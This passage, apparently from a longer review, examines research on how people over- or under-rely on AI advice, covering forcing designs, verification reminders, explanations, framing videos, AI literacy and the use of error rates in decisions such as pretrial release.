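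When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With forcing, people followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing undid less than half of the harm.

Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong would by itself have raised the total by almost five points. Since the total rose by only one point, people must have done about five points worse when the AI was right.

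Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed hard thinking. But only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. A design like this could widen the gap between people who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't.

Results from other settings are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The paper also reports that there was no known test of forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer chatbot conversations.

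### Reminders, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three aids for users of a language model. The researchers gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong.

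One group got only the model's advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The last group got the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the recommendation themselves.

Bo and colleagues concluded that the aids reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. The logic results show how both can be true. The table applies the published rates to 100 pieces of right advice and 100 pieces of wrong advice, all contradicting the person's first answer. It counts a decision as good if the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice.

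| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 56 | 110 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71 | 44 | 127 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52 | 38 | 114 |
| With the answer withheld | 58 | 37 | 121 |

Highlighting mostly made people warier of all advice. They followed 18 fewer pieces of wrong advice, so overreliance fell, but they also followed 14 fewer pieces of right advice. The net gain was only four good decisions in 200.

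The same wariness would lead to worse decisions if the model were more accurate. Suppose 80 of every 100 pieces of advice were right and people followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. They would make about 62 good decisions with plain advice and 54 with highlighting.

The researchers' main score divides the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow. It was 1.17 for plain advice and 1.62 with the reminder. People who ignore nearly all advice can still score well. Someone who followed 10 of 100 right pieces of advice and 5 of 100 wrong ones would score 2.0, but would lose the benefit of the other 90 right pieces.

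Only the reminder improved the score significantly, and only on the logic questions. Its *p*-value of 0.04 was the lowest of 12 such comparisons, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Still, the plain reminder had the best effect on behaviour, so it's odd that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this study as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a reminder that never goes away, though.

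The aids also had drawbacks. Participants found the advice less helpful when given any of them, and those who had to work out the answer took much longer. On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones.

A warning about a specific danger may work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a language model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their views by about half, without significantly lowering their general trust in generative AI. But a smaller change is not always better, because people who dismissed the model's accurate points along with its misleading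 ones would also have changed their views less.

### Machine, tool or companion

Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing people's idea of what a model is would change how they rely on it. In November 2024, the researchers showed Americans without specialised knowledge of AI one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The machine video described how language models generate text, the tool video described the tasks they suit, and the companion video presented them as social partners with intentions. The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

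The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. People who watched it attributed more thinking and emotion to the models, but not more bodily states such as tiredness. People who watched the machine or tool video had about the same beliefs about the models' minds as people who watched no video.

Although the companion video led people to credit the models with more of a mind, their trust in the models' output averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 after the tool video. People felt more confident about using language models after the machine or tool video than after no video, even though the five-minute videos gave them no practice.

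In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new people and had them answer questions with Theta's help. The companion video again raised ratings of the models' minds. But people accepted between 74% and 77% of Theta's answers whichever video they had seen, so changing their beliefs about what a model is had little effect on how often they relied on it.

The machine video made people more alert to contradictions. Those who watched it accepted 57% of self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. This was not necessarily an improvement, because half of the self-contradictory answers were right. With a real chatbot, rejecting such answers more often would help only if contradictions were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

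### AI literacy and judging one's own work

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more on a test taken with ChatGPT, and scored no higher. The 246 participants answered 20 LSAT questions and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65.

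The correlation was weak (0.21), with technical understanding accounting for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. In addition, participants rated their own understanding, and people who rate themselves generously on one scale may do the same on another. The study therefore gives little reason to think that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident.

In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised 452 people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. Those with ChatGPT overestimated by 3.8 questions and those without it by 3.9, so it is not clear that ChatGPT caused the overestimation.

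Trials of teaching people about AI have produced different results depending on what they measured. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the role of a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated theirs. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both had read about AI's limitations.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop for middle-school students improved how they used a language model in a science task but hardly changed how they rated themselves. Their self-ratings did not predict how well they did. A school that judged the workshop by these ratings would have concluded that it had failed.

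Overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too little. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 people, those who overrated their reasoning tended to reject good advice from an AI. A tutorial made their self-assessments more accurate. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a pattern across such research in which novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge are the best judges of it, and very frequent users may rely on it too much. This pattern does not show that people can learn too much about AI, because frequent use is not the same as knowledge.

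### Readable models, better explanations or error rates

Researchers also disagree about what to give people who have to act on a model's output. Suppose a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and a model estimates the risk that he will not return to court. The county could replace the model with one the judge can read, give her better explanations of the existing one, or tell her how often it is wrong.

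Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that people can read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that an opaque model should be used for decisions that deeply affect people's lives only if someone has proved that no interpretable model is about as accurate. A separate explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. A readable model avoids this problem. With one, the rejected applicant in the Shapley example could have seen that a job alone would not help him.

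Experiments support part of this argument. In the apartment-price study, seeing the model's formula helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. A judge could therefore read every line of a model and still miss a case it handles badly. Rudin's rule also does little to help chatbot users, because no readable model can write as well as a large language model. For simpler systems, such as feeds, designers can choose algorithms that people find easy to predict.

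Better explanations could reduce misplaced confidence by giving people something to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This suggests judging an explanation by how easily people can use it to spot a mistake.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, chosen so that six of the answers were right. People who also saw the model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, more than the 60% they would have got by accepting every answer. Those who saw only the answers got 48.5%. The explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, although people who saw them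 still failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

The result did not carry over to visual puzzles. In an experiment with 100 people, those who saw written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the probability the AI gave each option corrected 37.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and each group in both experiments had only 20 people. The results may differ because readers can check an argument about a short text against the text, but have more trouble checking a verbal description of shapes. Seeing arguments for and against an answer might also make checking easier.

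People who prefer error rates can reply that the judge mainly needs to know how often the model is wrong about defendants like this one. The county can measure that without understanding the model, and fluent writing cannot make the figure look better than it is. Explanations can also add confidence without adding accuracy. In another of the puzzle experiments, 27 people answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% to 48.8%, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

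However, people do not necessarily use error rates well. Cohen and colleagues had told these 27 people that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If the AI kept to that record, they would have done far better by accepting all its answers. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the model's probability for each option got 47.0% right, no better than those who saw only its answer.

Software could use the AI's probabilities to decide for people when to accept its answer. Using the puzzle answers of the people who saw probabilities, Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and kept the person's answer otherwise. They worked this out after the experiment, so the rule needs a test on new people and puzzles. The rule would also take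 many decisions away from the person, which a court might not accept.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate in one group. If a model is wrong about 30% of defendants without a fixed address, who make up a tenth of the total, and about 2% of the rest, its overall error rate is about 5%. A judge who knew only that figure would trust the model far too much when a defendant had no fixed address. The county would need to measure the error rate for each group separately, and again whenever it changed the model.
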